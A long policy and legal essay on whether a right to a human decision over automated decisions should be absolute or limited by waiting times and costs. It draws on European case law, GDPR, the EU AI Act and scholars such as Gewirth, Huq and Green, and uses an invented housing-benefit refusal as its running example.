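# Should a legal right to a human decision be absolute, or limited by waiting times and costs?

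## What a right to a human decision is

A right to a human decision is a legal entitlement to have a person, rather than a machine, decide something important in someone's life, such as whether they get a state benefit or a bank loan, or how a court rules on their case. Versions of it exist in the laws of Europe, China and several American states, and in an African treaty, but they differ a good deal in what they guarantee.

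Suppose a woman who works shifts in two shops applies for help with her rent. The housing office's software compares the income she declared with payroll records, counts a late payment as an extra month's wages, calculates that she earns too much and sends a refusal within the hour. Nobody at the office has opened her file. This is an automated decision, meaning one made about a person by a machine without meaningful human involvement. For the decision to be human, someone would have to look at her evidence and have the authority, information and time to depart from what the software proposes. The British data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses a similar case in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). In that case, a social security system uses profiling to determine whether someone qualifies for a benefit and how much they receive,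 and the ICO notes that the amount could affect the person's ability to rent or buy a home.

Such mistakes have happened on a large scale. The White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* describes a fraud-detection system for unemployment insurance that wrongly flagged people with slight discrepancies in their files. They lost wages and tax refunds without any chance to explain themselves to a person.

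The woman in the example wants a caseworker to read her payslips. That might take half an hour, whereas the software needs no caseworker. If many refused applicants ask for the same thing, the office must hire more caseworkers, let people wait, or turn some of them away. The policy question is whether the law should forbid the office from making people wait or turning them away, however much hiring costs, or let it ration human decisions by delay and price.

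### Three forms of the right

*The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of machine decision-making, and a right to exclude machines entirely from particular kinds of decision. These rights differ in who has to act and in when they take up human time.

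Human review comes after the machine has decided. The woman has to notice the refusal, find out that she can challenge it, and ask for a review. The office uses caseworkers' time only for people who ask, but by then the refusal may already have cost them a month's rent.

With an opt-out, she chooses a human before any decision is made, perhaps by ticking a box on the application form. She still has to act, and must do so without knowing whether the software would have approved her. Caseworkers therefore spend some of their time on people the software would have paid anyway. The White House's Blueprint proposed an opt-out "where appropriate" and said that nobody should be disadvantaged for using it. It also called for human review as a fallback, so the two can be combined.

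A ban on automated decisions requires the institution to assign a person to every case in the class, even if the applicant does nothing or does not care who decides. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Canada's federal directive on automated decision-making, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a system is at one of its two highest impact levels. A ban can also cover only refusals. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model for distributing humanitarian aid, adopts the rule that the system may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own".

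These forms differ widely in cost, as some invented figures show. Suppose the housing office receives 100,000 applications a year and its software would refuse 20,000 of them. If one refused applicant in ten asks for review, caseworkers see 2,000 files. If one applicant in twenty opts out at the start, they see 5,000. Under a ban on machine refusals they see 20,000, and under a complete ban 100,000. At half an hour a file, the work ranges from 1,000 hours to 50,000. A cost objection that is very strong against a complete ban may therefore be weak against review on request.

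Legal texts do not always make clear whether they prohibit automated decisions or give individuals a right to opt out of them. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) traces the European Union's first rule on the subject, Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, to a 1978 French act that prohibited automated court decisions. It treats the article as something close to a prohibition, but notes the legal scholar Lee Bygrave's suggestion that it might allow automated decisions to which the person does not object. The international lawyer Yuval Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), reads the same article as an individual right to opt out. Article 15's successor, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), kept the ambiguous wording of a right "not to be subject to" such decisions.

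### Contact, explanation and decision

People who complain that they "can't get through to a human" may want human contact rather than a human decision. Shany, in *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* (2024), treats human contact as a possible right of its own, covering the patient who prefers a human nurse, the pupil who wants a human tutor and the caller who would like a real person in the call centre. None of these involves a ruling on anyone's entitlement. A telephone call can lead to a human decision only if the person who answers has the power to change the outcome. If the woman telephones the housing office and a sympathetic operator reads the refusal back to her but cannot alter it, she has had only human contact. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), by contrast, imagines an insurer whose customer can ring up and ask a human to reconsider the automated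 decision behind her contract.

A third right is the right to an explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people, for certain high-risk systems, to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the right to an explanation in EU law now amounts to an account of how the person's data led to the result, good enough to let her check and contest it. Software can produce much of that with little human time, so the dispute over rationing hardly applies to it. But an explanation does not change the refusal. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that explanations alone do not even satisfy the right to contest a decision. People also need to know which values the system used for them and whether other, equally good models would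 have given a different result. They need to be able to try a limited number of alternative inputs and to supply information that the system lacked. "Income too high" is an explanation of sorts for the woman with two jobs, but she needs to see that the late payment was listed as an extra month's wages.

One case in the Blueprint shows how all three differ. A hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's, and she could not get pain relief. She tracked down the explanation and saw doctors in person, but they were afraid to override the system, so she still went without it.

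### What makes a decision human

The doctors in that case had the evidence and presumably the time, but they lacked authority, or at least the confidence to use it. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, includes among its conditions for effective oversight that operators can act independently "without fear of repercussions". A caseworker whose manager questions every reversal has the formal authority to overturn decisions but can't use it freely.

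The human must also see the evidence. The ICO's draft guidance says they should take into account the data and factors behind the decision, and have enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. Under the guidance, designing the system does not count, because that happens long before anyone applies, and neither does typing in the data. Occasional spot checks do not count either, because they leave some people's cases unchecked.

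The ICO also requires the human to act while the outcome can still change. A minimum length for the review is harder to set by rule, and the guidance does not specify one. Yet without enough time the other two conditions do little good, because an official with full powers and the complete file is not making the decision if she has to move on before reading it.

Suppose an official must sign every refusal that the software drafts, and she gets through sixty an hour. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a human a "gate" if the process cannot do without their contribution, and a "switch" if they can step in but their absence stops nothing. The official is a gate, however routine her signature. A colleague who could halt refusals before they go out, but need not approve them, is a switch. Neither label settles whether a human decided. Baum and Laux argue that the right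 causal position is typically necessary but not sufficient, and that the person also needs capacity, information and authority. Whether the official decides therefore depends on what she has in front of her during the minute she spends on each case. A minute may be enough if the screen shows two payslips and a total, but if the file has forty pages and the screen shows only a score, the software is still making the decision.

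A witness before the Canadian Parliament said that people often rubber-stamp automated decisions so that their organisations can escape legal rules, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that this could work under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act's safeguards apply only where "meaningful human involvement" is missing, so a formal human presence may be enough to avoid them even though the machine in effect decides alone. The practice is hard to catch because an outsider can hardly ever prove that a human really made a decision, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) observes. *Unequal Uncertainty* suggests that the strongest protection is probably to make officials give reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the machine. That seems right, though writing reasons also takes time.

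A reviewer who asks a second AI for advice is a harder case. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgement alongside a machine from people who form it *through* one. In their first example, a radiologist examines a scan that software has flagged, considers the patient's history and then decides about further tests. In their second, a surgeon sees the tissue through a digital overlay. By the same distinction, if a reviewer in the housing office reads the payslips, reaches a view and then asks a second system whether she has missed anything, she has made a human decision. If she reads only the second system's summary of the file, she has not seen the evidence and has no way of noticing if the summary repeats the error about the late payment. Many real reviewers will fall between these two cases, and it is doubtful that any definition can classify all of them.

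A procedure can use AI and still give people a real human decision. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests a procedure in which a human and an AI first assess a case independently, and a second human decides if they disagree. At least one human approves every final decision. Across six datasets, the procedure performed better than humans deciding without AI, and cost less. The procedure meets the definition if the humans see the evidence.

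Sending only the doubtful cases to a person does not give applicants a right to a human decision. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes systems that pass their low-confidence outputs to a human and try to limit the number of such cases because human effort is scarce. This may be a sensible use of staff, but it means the machine's confidence determines who gets a person. The software in the rent case was confident and wrong, so such a system would not have sent that case to a person.

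### How widely governments have endorsed it

*The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay as having endorsed some form of the right, and says that together they govern most of the world's population. But an endorsement can be as little as a line in a set of ethics guidelines, and some do not last. In late 2025, *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (Shany, 2025) called the White House's Blueprint "now-abandoned".

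Binding texts are fewer and differ in what they guarantee. In a 2023 survey, Shany found the right in consumer laws of some American states and in China's Personal Information Protection Law, which lets people demand an explanation of a significant automated decision and reject it if a machine alone made it. He also found it in two treaties. The African Union's convention on cyber security and personal data, in force since June 2023 among 15 states, provides that people shall not be subject to certain automated decisions at all. The Council of Europe's Convention 108+ guarantees only that nobody will face such a decision "without having his or her views taken into consideration". In December 2023, by Shany's count, it had 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed.

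In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) concluded from this record that the right was "well on its way" to becoming a universal human right. He based that judgement on three kinds of justification that have accompanied new human rights in the past, which are moral claims, an analysis of the problem, and broad political support. He found the first two in the documents behind the right. Lawmakers seldom claimed broad political support, but he expected that to change. He acknowledges that his method is mostly descriptive. It shows whether people have argued for the right in the customary way but doesn't assess whether their arguments are good.

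Others dispute the need for such a right. Richard Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2023), in *AI*, an article for The Conversation, argues that existing law would protect people well enough if governments implemented it effectively. Jeremias Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, argues that the right has failed on every rationale offered for it, from accuracy to dignity, and would replace it with other ways of giving people a say before and after decisions. Even Shany, the right's most persistent advocate, calls it "relative in nature" in his 2025 white paper and would let states restrict it by law, as far as is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

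### What "limited by delay or cost" can mean

Shany's examples of acceptable limits contain two different rules. He thinks scale, cost and efficiency can justify leaving matters such as tax rates and parking tickets to machines, which takes a whole class of decisions out of the initial right. He also accepts that people who then challenge a machine's decision may have to bear "reasonable costs and procedural requirements", which restricts access to a human without removing it.

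The possible rules would affect the woman with the rent refusal in different ways. The office might owe her a caseworker's decision but have no deadline, so that she waits eight months. Interim protection, a rule that someone whose benefit is in dispute keeps it until a human has decided, would make the wait easier for a tenant whose payments the software had stopped, but a new applicant like her has no payment to keep. The office might instead charge a fee, which could be trivial for some applicants but equal to a week's food for others. It might refuse disputes over less than a minimum amount, say £200. Or the law might set a cost ceiling, an amount the office must spend on human decisions each year before it may decline further requests. Her chances could then depend on whether she applied in April or in February.

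Which limits are workable also depends on the form of the right. A fee suits an opt-out or a review, where somebody makes a request, but under a ban nobody does, so there is no obvious person to charge. If a ban had a ceiling, an office that reached it would have to either let the machine decide after all or decide nothing until the next budget.

The White House's Blueprint dealt with scarcity differently. It called for the availability of human review, including staffing, to be proportionate to what was at stake, and for review to be immediate where delay itself would cause harm. It also called for public reports of the mean and maximum wait.

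An office can also save money without restricting access to caseworkers, by giving them less time for each case. The EDPS (2026) checklist on human intervention accepts that lower-risk processing may justify "lighter approaches" to oversight, and few would object to this for a parking ticket. But an office that cuts the time per case from half an hour to ten minutes, and later to one, will at some point stop giving applicants human decisions, without ever having to announce a fee or a queue.

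## What it means for a right to be absolute or limited

If a right is absolute, no cost, delay or competing interest can justify overriding it within its scope. The philosopher Alan Gewirth gave the standard account in "Are There Any Absolute Rights?" (1981), calling a right absolute when it "cannot be overridden in any circumstances". Mavronicola (2012), in *What is an ‘absolute right’?*, adapts his vocabulary for lawyers. Someone who fails to do what a right requires infringes it. They violate the right if they have no sufficient justification, and override it if they do.

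Suppose the law entitles the woman with the rent refusal to a caseworker, but the housing office tells her that its budget has run out. The office has infringed her right. If the right is absolute, the lack of money is no defence. The office may restrict a qualified right for a good enough reason, and by no more than that reason requires, so it could argue that its lack of money justifies the restriction.

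In Gewirth's own, more extreme example, terrorists threaten to destroy a city unless a man called Abrams tortures his mother to death. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) explains that Gewirth thinks Abrams must refuse, because the terrorists' own action comes between his refusal and the deaths, which makes the terrorists responsible. Jerrold Levinson criticised the argument, and Gewirth answered him in *There are absolute rights* (1982). They disagreed about whether any absolute rights exist, but Mavronicola points out that Levinson accepted the definition.

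Mavronicola argues against Gewirth that if an intervening wrongdoer always removed responsibility, the state would have no duty to protect anyone from rape, since the rapist's action also intervenes. But rights can require a state to act as well as to hold back, and a right to a human decision requires somebody to provide a human to make it. Mavronicola allows some latitude in duties to act. Police who have caught a kidnapper must question him and search for the missing child, but their duty to rescue the child doesn't include torturing the kidnapper. She therefore separates the question of whether anything can displace a right from the question of what the right covers.

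European human-rights law includes both absolute and limited rights. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment without exception, even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. In *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), the British government asked the European Court of Human Rights to balance that ban against a state's reasons for expelling someone, and the court refused (Mavronicola, 2026, *Absoluteness affirmed and absoluteness denied*). However, the court has held since 1975 that the right of access to a court is not absolute.

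### Four things people call limits

When people say that a right "has limits", they may mean that it has a narrow scope, that it has exceptions, that the holder must meet conditions to use it, or that the authorities may override it. A law with a narrow scope might cover benefit refusals but not parking fines. An exception might apply where the applicant has agreed to let software decide. Conditions could include filling in a form, paying £10 or waiting six weeks. The authorities would be overriding the right if an applicant met every condition and they still refused her a human decision because a caseworker would cost too much. Only this last kind of limit is incompatible with an absolute right, which by definition cannot be overridden.

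In practice the other three can have the same effect. Gewirth ruled out exceptions like the one in a right "not to be tortured unless that would prevent a catastrophe", because no catastrophe could override a right whose wording already permits torture to prevent one. The Pomona College notes acknowledge uncertainty about exactly what rule separates the acceptable exceptions from the others. A right to a human decision "except where the office cannot afford one" has the same defect as Gewirth's example, because the office could refuse whenever money was short and the right would still be called absolute.

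Scope is open to the same manipulation, and judges have disagreed about it in extradition cases. In *Wellington*, a 2008 British case, Lord Hoffmann argued that the desirability of extraditing someone should count in deciding whether the punishment awaiting him was bad enough to be "inhuman and degrading". Lord Scott replied that the standard had to be constant, or the ban would not be absolute. In 2022 the Strasbourg court rejected the idea of a different threshold for extradition, but pressure on the threshold has continued. In May 2026 the foreign ministers of all 46 Council of Europe states reaffirmed that the ban is absolute. Kanstinger (2026) reports in *Committee of Ministers* that they also said the threshold of severity should remain "high and constant", to avoid unnecessary constraints on expulsions.

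Mavronicola calls the proper way to assess whether treatment is degrading "relative, not relativist". The answer depends on facts about the treatment and the person who suffers it, but not on how much the state would gain by it. The same distinction helps in judging how long a caseworker should spend on a file. She can properly spend less time on a short file than on a long one. But if she spends five minutes on a long file because there is a queue, the office has let its backlog affect what counts as a human decision, much as Lord Hoffmann let the desirability of extradition affect what counts as inhuman punishment.

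Conditions can also defeat a right, even when each looks reasonable. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024) gives examples from cases on the right to a fair trial. France could require lawyers to file electronically, but the court found a violation where the online form would have forced a lawyer to use the wrong legal concepts. In a Swiss case, the time limit for asbestos claims had nearly always expired before the cancer appeared. A one-month limit for challenging an automated refusal would have a similar effect if the applicant could not find out within that month that a machine had refused her.

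A broad right may give people very little. Mr Ashingdane, a British psychiatric patient whose case produced the leading test for limits on access to a court, relied on a statute that required the health minister to provide hospital accommodation to meet "all reasonable requirements". The Strasbourg court thought the breadth of this duty left the minister so much discretion that national courts could not fully enforce it.

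### A narrow rule with no exception for cost

At the other extreme, France bars courts from basing any decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. A National Assembly committee adopted this rule in *Amendement N° CL104* (Forteza, 2018), which dealt with one part of the 1978 data-protection act. The same wording also opens Article 47, the act's general provision on automated decisions since its renumbering in 2019.

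The rule makes no exception for consent, urgency or expense. Even a year's backlog does not allow a court to sentence by personality score. Parliament could repeal the rule, so it is only near-absolute, but while it is in force no judge or ministry can weigh it against savings.

Its scope is narrow, however. The Senate's version, *Amendement N° COM-60* (Joissains, 2018), would have prohibited basing any court decision on profiling. The committee's wording covers only decisions that assess behaviour, and only when they are based on processing meant to evaluate personality. Software that calculates the interest on an unpaid invoice meets neither condition.

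The ban goes further than a right to a human decision in one respect. It forbids a court to use such processing as *a* basis for its decision, whereas for other significant decisions the French text prohibits only using it as the *sole* basis. A judge who considers the file and then rests the sentence on a personality score has made a human decision but may still have broken the rule. The rule for other decisions also has exceptions. An amendment from the Assemblée nationale lists contracts, as well as individual administrative decisions if the processing does not use certain sensitive data. French law can therefore let software alone refuse someone a benefit.

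### The European test for limiting access to a court

The Strasbourg court developed its test for limits in cases about a right that it reads into the convention. In *Golder v. the United Kingdom* (1975), the Home Secretary had refused to let a prisoner consult a solicitor about suing a prison officer for libel. The court found that the guarantee of a fair trial implies a right to bring a claim. But it added that this right calls for regulation, which may vary with the "needs and resources of the community", so money has been a consideration from the start.

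*Case of Ashingdane v. the United Kingdom* (1985) turned this into the test that the court still uses. If a rule restricts someone's access, the court looks for a legitimate aim, which the government has to state. It then asks whether there is a "reasonable relationship of proportionality" between the means and the aim. The restriction also must not reduce the person's access so far that it impairs the "very essence" of the right.

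Ashingdane was a detained patient in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. A labour dispute delayed his transfer to a more liberal hospital, keeping him in Broadmoor nineteen months longer than his condition required. The courts blocked his lawsuit under a 1959 act that protected those responsible for mental patients from litigation. The Strasbourg court accepted the aim of sparing hospital staff unfair harassment, though it said that protecting the health department and the local health authority called for "closer scrutiny". It also considered that he could still have sued for negligence or bad faith with the High Court's permission, but he alleged neither. By six votes to one, the court found no violation of his right to a court, although it acknowledged that in human terms he had suffered an injustice.

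British judges require slightly more before they accept a restriction on a qualified right. 39 Essex Chambers, a set of barristers, takes a four-stage test from the *Bank Mellat (No 2)* judgment, and one stage is whether the measure goes further than necessary. A measure reasonably related to its aim could still fail that stage if a milder one would have worked. For instance, the housing office could save money by refusing to hear disputes under £200, but it might save as much by letting caseworkers settle small disputes from the documents, without a hearing.

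Whether a limit is proportionate also depends on the stakes and the stage of the case. The European Court of Human Rights has allowed rules that require people to hire a lawyer for cases in a country's highest court. But in a 2023 case from North Macedonia, it found such a rule disproportionate because the claim was simple and repetitive and the lawyer cost too much relative to the claim's value.

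Proportionality involves weighing a restriction against its benefits, so a large enough saving might justify requiring a long form or a modest fee. But no saving can justify impairing the essence of the right, which works like a small absolute right inside a qualified one. It is hard to say where the essence begins. The Ashingdane judgment dealt with essence and proportionality in a single sentence, and a court that always decides them together gives little guidance on how they differ.

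### What the essence of a human decision would be

In *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka*, Farooqui (2026) says that no European court has yet had to rule on a machine judge, but argues that the right to a fair trial already implies a human one. Farooqui's proposed right would require human judges to make or "superintend" every final ruling that affects a person's rights or duties, and human final authority is the first of its six elements. "Superintend" is too weak to define the essence of the right, because a judge could superintend a system that decides ten thousand cases a year and never open one of them.

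A better candidate is a real human decision that the person can actually get while a different answer could still help. If a caseworker reaches the woman's file only after she has lost the flat, his decision may be right but no use to her. The Strasbourg court similarly requires a "clear, practical opportunity to challenge" an interference with one's rights. It has said that excessive delay can make access to a court meaningless, and it treats costs beyond a person's means in much the same way.

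On this view, the essence of the right excludes much that people may reasonably want, such as a meeting in person, a choice of caseworker or an answer within a week. An office could restrict these for proportionate reasons. The essence also excludes having a human decide first, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Someone who wants a human to correct errors can accept review after a machine refusal, provided it comes in time. But people who find it degrading to be judged by a machine at all will say that the machine's decision has already harmed them.

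### Whether a right that needs scarce labour can be absolute

In *The Cost of Rights* (1999), the political theorist Stephen Holmes and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that every enforceable right costs public money. Even a right to be left alone needs courts to uphold it and officials to restrain other officials. They conclude that no right that costs money can be absolute, since public money is limited and has other good uses. Their argument applies especially strongly to a right to a human decision, because it entitles each person to someone's labour, which must be paid for in every case.

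Part of the answer is that "cannot" can refer to ability or to permission. Mavronicola observes that a murderer who escapes the police doesn't refute the prohibition of murder. Similarly, an office without caseworkers may be unable to respect the woman's right, but that doesn't entitle it to ignore the right. In *Poltoratskiy v. Ukraine* (2003), the Strasbourg court held that a lack of resources cannot in principle justify prison conditions bad enough to breach the torture article, which is an absolute ban.

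A shortage of staff is also partly a budget choice. In the invented housing office, having a human decide every case that the software would refuse takes 10,000 hours a year. If a caseworker works about 1,500 hours a year, that means paying about seven caseworkers, while review on request needs less than one. An office that says it has no staff for this may mean that it prefers to spend the money on something else, and it may already have taken the savings from the software.

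But this reply has limits, because nobody can train judges in a month, and a recession can double the number of applications before the office starts hiring. While an official spends an hour on one applicant's payslips, another applicant, who may have an equally good claim, has to wait. Calling the right absolute does not settle which of them should come first.

A prohibition is easier to make absolute than a promise of labour. A rule that no machine may refuse a benefit can be absolute even in an office with no caseworkers, because the office can always comply by paying. It could also comply by leaving the application unanswered, so the rule would do little for the woman unless it set a date after which she was paid. Holmes and Sunstein's argument is therefore strong against an absolute right to as much human attention as anyone asks for, but much weaker against an absolute ban on certain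 harmful decisions by machine, where the state can either find the staff or not do the harm.

### Five cases

The right to a human decision is easiest to make absolute for prison sentences, because the harm is grave, the cases are easy to identify, and in most countries a judge already deals with each one. No one could then be sentenced to prison by a machine, even when judges were scarce. But a shortage of judges could still keep a defendant in custody while he waits for trial, so the right would protect him fully only if the law also limited how long he can be held.

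Removing a child from its parents is just as grave, but doing nothing may be dangerous. If software reports at midnight that a child is at risk, the state cannot safely wait until Monday for a human to look. An absolute right would still let a social worker decide on the doorstep to take the child away, because that is a human decision as long as she judges what she finds and does not just carry out the software's instruction. The right would, however, require the state to keep somebody on call. The European Court of Human Rights has taken a similar position on urgent changes to where a child lives. These may sometimes be made before the final judgment, but the parent concerned must be able to apply to a court before they take effect. Urgent removals are rare enough that the cost of on-call staff is a poor reason for an exception.

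Benefit refusals are numerous, and the harm from one can range from the loss of a few pounds to the loss of a home. The law could ban machine refusals absolutely, but the invented office would then have to pay for seven caseworkers or pay benefits to some people who don't qualify. A qualified right to review would cost less, and it would let the office require a form, set a deadline and make people wait for some time. A review that came after an eviction would still violate the essence of the right.

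Shany would let a machine make the first decision on a parking fine, and it is hard to object when a camera has photographed the car and the ticket is small. But a driver whose number plate the camera misread still needs a way to reach a person. Excluding all parking fines from the right because the stakes are low would be simple to administer, but an unpaid fine can grow and end with bailiffs at the door, when the stakes are no longer low. A qualified right, with human review on request, handles such cases better than a fixed exclusion.

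A sensible right to a human decision would not normally cover the filtering of an e-mail. Spam filters sort millions of messages, usually without deciding anything important about the sender, and a right that covered each message would be either ruinously expensive to honour or not honoured at all. But suppose the woman e-mails her payslips to the housing office and the filter discards them. A caseworker then opens her file, finds no evidence and confirms the refusal. The filtering alone still gives her no right to a human, but because the caseworker never saw what she sent, he has not made a human decision about her rent.

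## The reasons for wanting a human to decide, and the limits each allows

How far the right to a human decision can be limited depends on its purpose. A six-week wait for a caseworker may be acceptable if the right is meant to correct errors, but not if it is meant to spare people from being judged by a machine.

Defenders of the right give four main reasons for it: humans catch machines' mistakes, people deserve a hearing from someone who can understand them, somebody should answer for each decision, and a human should have the last word. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the Chicago law professor Aziz Huq tested versions of most of these and concluded that none justifies a general right. His objections are much stronger against some reasons than others.

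### Accuracy

A person who reviews a machine's decisions will sometimes notice a mistake, but Huq disputes that adding a person reduces the total number of mistakes.

Huq discusses a real case much like the woman's. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, and she could not get federal housing assistance. The error was found only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq finds the case troubling but misleading, because it shows a reviewer correcting an error and leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce elsewhere. In a 2018 study that he cites, probation officers who overrode a risk-assessment tool made it less accurate overall, and a 2016 study of federal probation officers found much the same. He also cites the American federal sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm and which judges once had to follow. After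 the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

So whether humans do better depends on the machine, the task and the reviewer, and the answer can easily change. In an invented example, the housing office's caseworkers review 2,000 refusals a year, correcting 80% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturning 5% of the right ones. If one refusal in ten is wrong, they correct 160 errors and make 90 new ones. If the software improves until only one in twenty is wrong, the same caseworkers correct 80 errors and make 95.

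Some errors do more harm than others, but this count weighs them all equally. Paying a tenant who earns slightly too much wastes money that, as Huq says, could have gone to somebody in need. A tenant who qualifies but is refused may lose her flat. Criminal courts treat a wrongful conviction as far worse than a wrongful acquittal, and a benefits office could reasonably accept 95 overpayments to prevent 80 wrongful refusals.

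The studies of probation officers also concern one task, forecasting whether someone will reoffend. The woman's caseworker instead has to find out whether a payment that the software counted as a month's wages really was one, and she has payslips that the software didn't have. Huq replies that where the law fixes a closed list of relevant facts, new information from the applicant rarely matters. One of his examples is a speed limit of 50 miles per hour, but a driver with no excuse for speeding can still say that the camera photographed somebody else's car. The rules on rent help may be just as rigid, and the income figure they are applied to may still be wrong.

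Huq's other replies are better. He doubts that the people who ask for review will be the ones with good grounds, since wealth, education and class probably predict who appeals. He also says that if a system keeps making the same mistake, the office should repair the system instead of correcting cases one at a time. He is right, but somebody has to notice the mistake first, and Huq accepts that individual reviews, along with audits, might help with that.

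In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 policy documents from around the world that call for such oversight, 23 of them laws or bills, and compared what they expect of people with research on how people use algorithms. He concludes that the vast majority of the research suggests people cannot reliably do any of the things the policies ask. The policies may even do harm, because having a human in the process makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors blame a junior official. Green would make agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before using it.

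Green uses "oversight" to mean human judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a result, as when a judge reads a risk score before deciding on bail. That description fits the official who signs sixty refusals an hour better than it fits a caseworker who opens one file because the applicant has said what is wrong with it and attached proof. His evidence therefore seems more relevant to a ban on automated decisions, under which officials must look at every case, than to review on request.

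How an office combines people and machines also matters. In the hybrid confirmation tree, the 2026 procedure described earlier, the human forms a view independently of the AI, which makes it harder to defer to the machine. The procedure did better than humans deciding without AI, but that does not answer Huq's complaint that people make good machines worse.

A system can also be accurate on average but wrong about a particular person. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, point out that every statistical rule fails for some people through no fault of theirs. People like them may be rare in the training data, the model may be too simple, or its makers may have trained it on one population and used it on another. Sometimes the data lack a fact that matters, as in the woman's case, where the payroll records don't distinguish a late payment from extra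 wages.

Humans misjudge unusual people too, but Cen and Raghavan worry that if many employers use the same hiring software, it may reject the same candidate everywhere. Different managers make different mistakes, so one of them may hire her. Cen and Raghavan argue that a decision-maker should take more care to rule out the possibility that someone is an exception as the potential harm grows, and should presume that the person is an exception when the potential harm is great. They cite a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because the sentencer had to consider the individual offender's character and record.

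Their argument doesn't always require a human. Software that detected two payments in one month, asked the woman about them and checked with her employer might take enough care. But as long as the office's software does none of this, a caseworker is the obvious substitute.

If the reason for wanting a human to decide is accuracy, the right can be limited a good deal. A wait is tolerable if the correction still comes in time to help, though for a tenant behind on her rent that may mean within weeks. A fee would discourage some hopeless requests, but if money already influences who appeals, a fee makes that problem worse. A minimum stake fits Cen and Raghavan's view that trivial decisions need only cursory attention, but it can exclude small errors that add up. If a software fault takes £15 from each of 20,000 tenants, none of them meets a £200 minimum, and the office has kept £300,000 of their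 money. For such cases a regular audit would do more than a right to review, which few people would use to recover £15.

### A hearing and respect

Some people would want a human to decide even if machines never made mistakes. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that legal procedures show people respect by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them. If only another person can understand that view, then software could give the woman the correct amount of rent help without showing her that respect.

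In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2021) discuss this argument and report two experiments on whether ordinary Americans share the intuition behind it. In September 2020, 1,710 people each read one story about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a marijuana charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He always lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow how the decision was made. They described the human and the algorithm as equally competent. At the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the researchers told readers that the algorithm could assess his credibility and emotions. Readers then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

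An algorithm scored 0.47 points lower than a human on average. A hearing added about 0.3 points, and so did a decision that people could follow. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people and only the bail story. This time the algorithm scored 0.58 points lower, and a hearing added 0.29. Their estimates imply these average ratings:

| Who decided on bail | Without a hearing | With a hearing |
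|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

Readers evidently saw some point in addressing a computer. But offering a hearing closed less than half of the gap between the algorithm and a human who held none. When the human held one too, the gap was no smaller than when neither did. The algorithm roughly matched the human only when it offered both a hearing and an understandable decision and the human offered neither. Chen and colleagues conclude that better procedure could make robot judges acceptable. Their results support this where the alternative is a poor human procedure, but not where people could have a good one.

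The researchers also estimated why the human judge seemed fairer. Readers' belief that he was more accurate explained about 29% of the gap, and their belief that he was more thorough explained 27%. The sense that he understood John explained 12%, and the sense that John had been able to have his say explained only 2%. These percentages assume that, apart from the things the researchers controlled for, nothing influenced both these beliefs and the fairness ratings. This is a strong assumption, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody can verify it. If the figures are roughly right, much of the preference for human judges comes from a belief about accuracy, and it may weaken as machines improve. But the readers were judging a stranger's case on a screen, and people may care more about having their say when their own flat is at stake.

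Huq questions whether human decisions are more respectful. In a busy welfare office, an applicant may have to describe her troubles to a stranger who judges her within minutes and may dislike her, whereas a machine feels no contempt. The law professor Cary Coglianese agrees in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), and adds that many people might prefer automated government to perfunctory officials or to waiting years for a decision.

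This is a good reason to let people choose a machine, but it does little to justify stopping them from choosing a human, since the woman knows better than the office which she would find humiliating. Huq suspects that the wish for a human may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" that later generations may not share. But he admits in a footnote that he cannot fully answer someone who thinks the state's moral legitimacy depends on people taking part in person.

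If Huq is right that wanting a human to decide is a matter of taste, a fee seems fair, much as an airline may charge for a window seat. But if it is a matter of respect, a fee means that the office shows respect only to those who can pay. A queue is easier to defend, provided that everyone joins the same one and no machine decides while they wait. The second condition favours an opt-out over later review, because a review begins only after the machine has decided.

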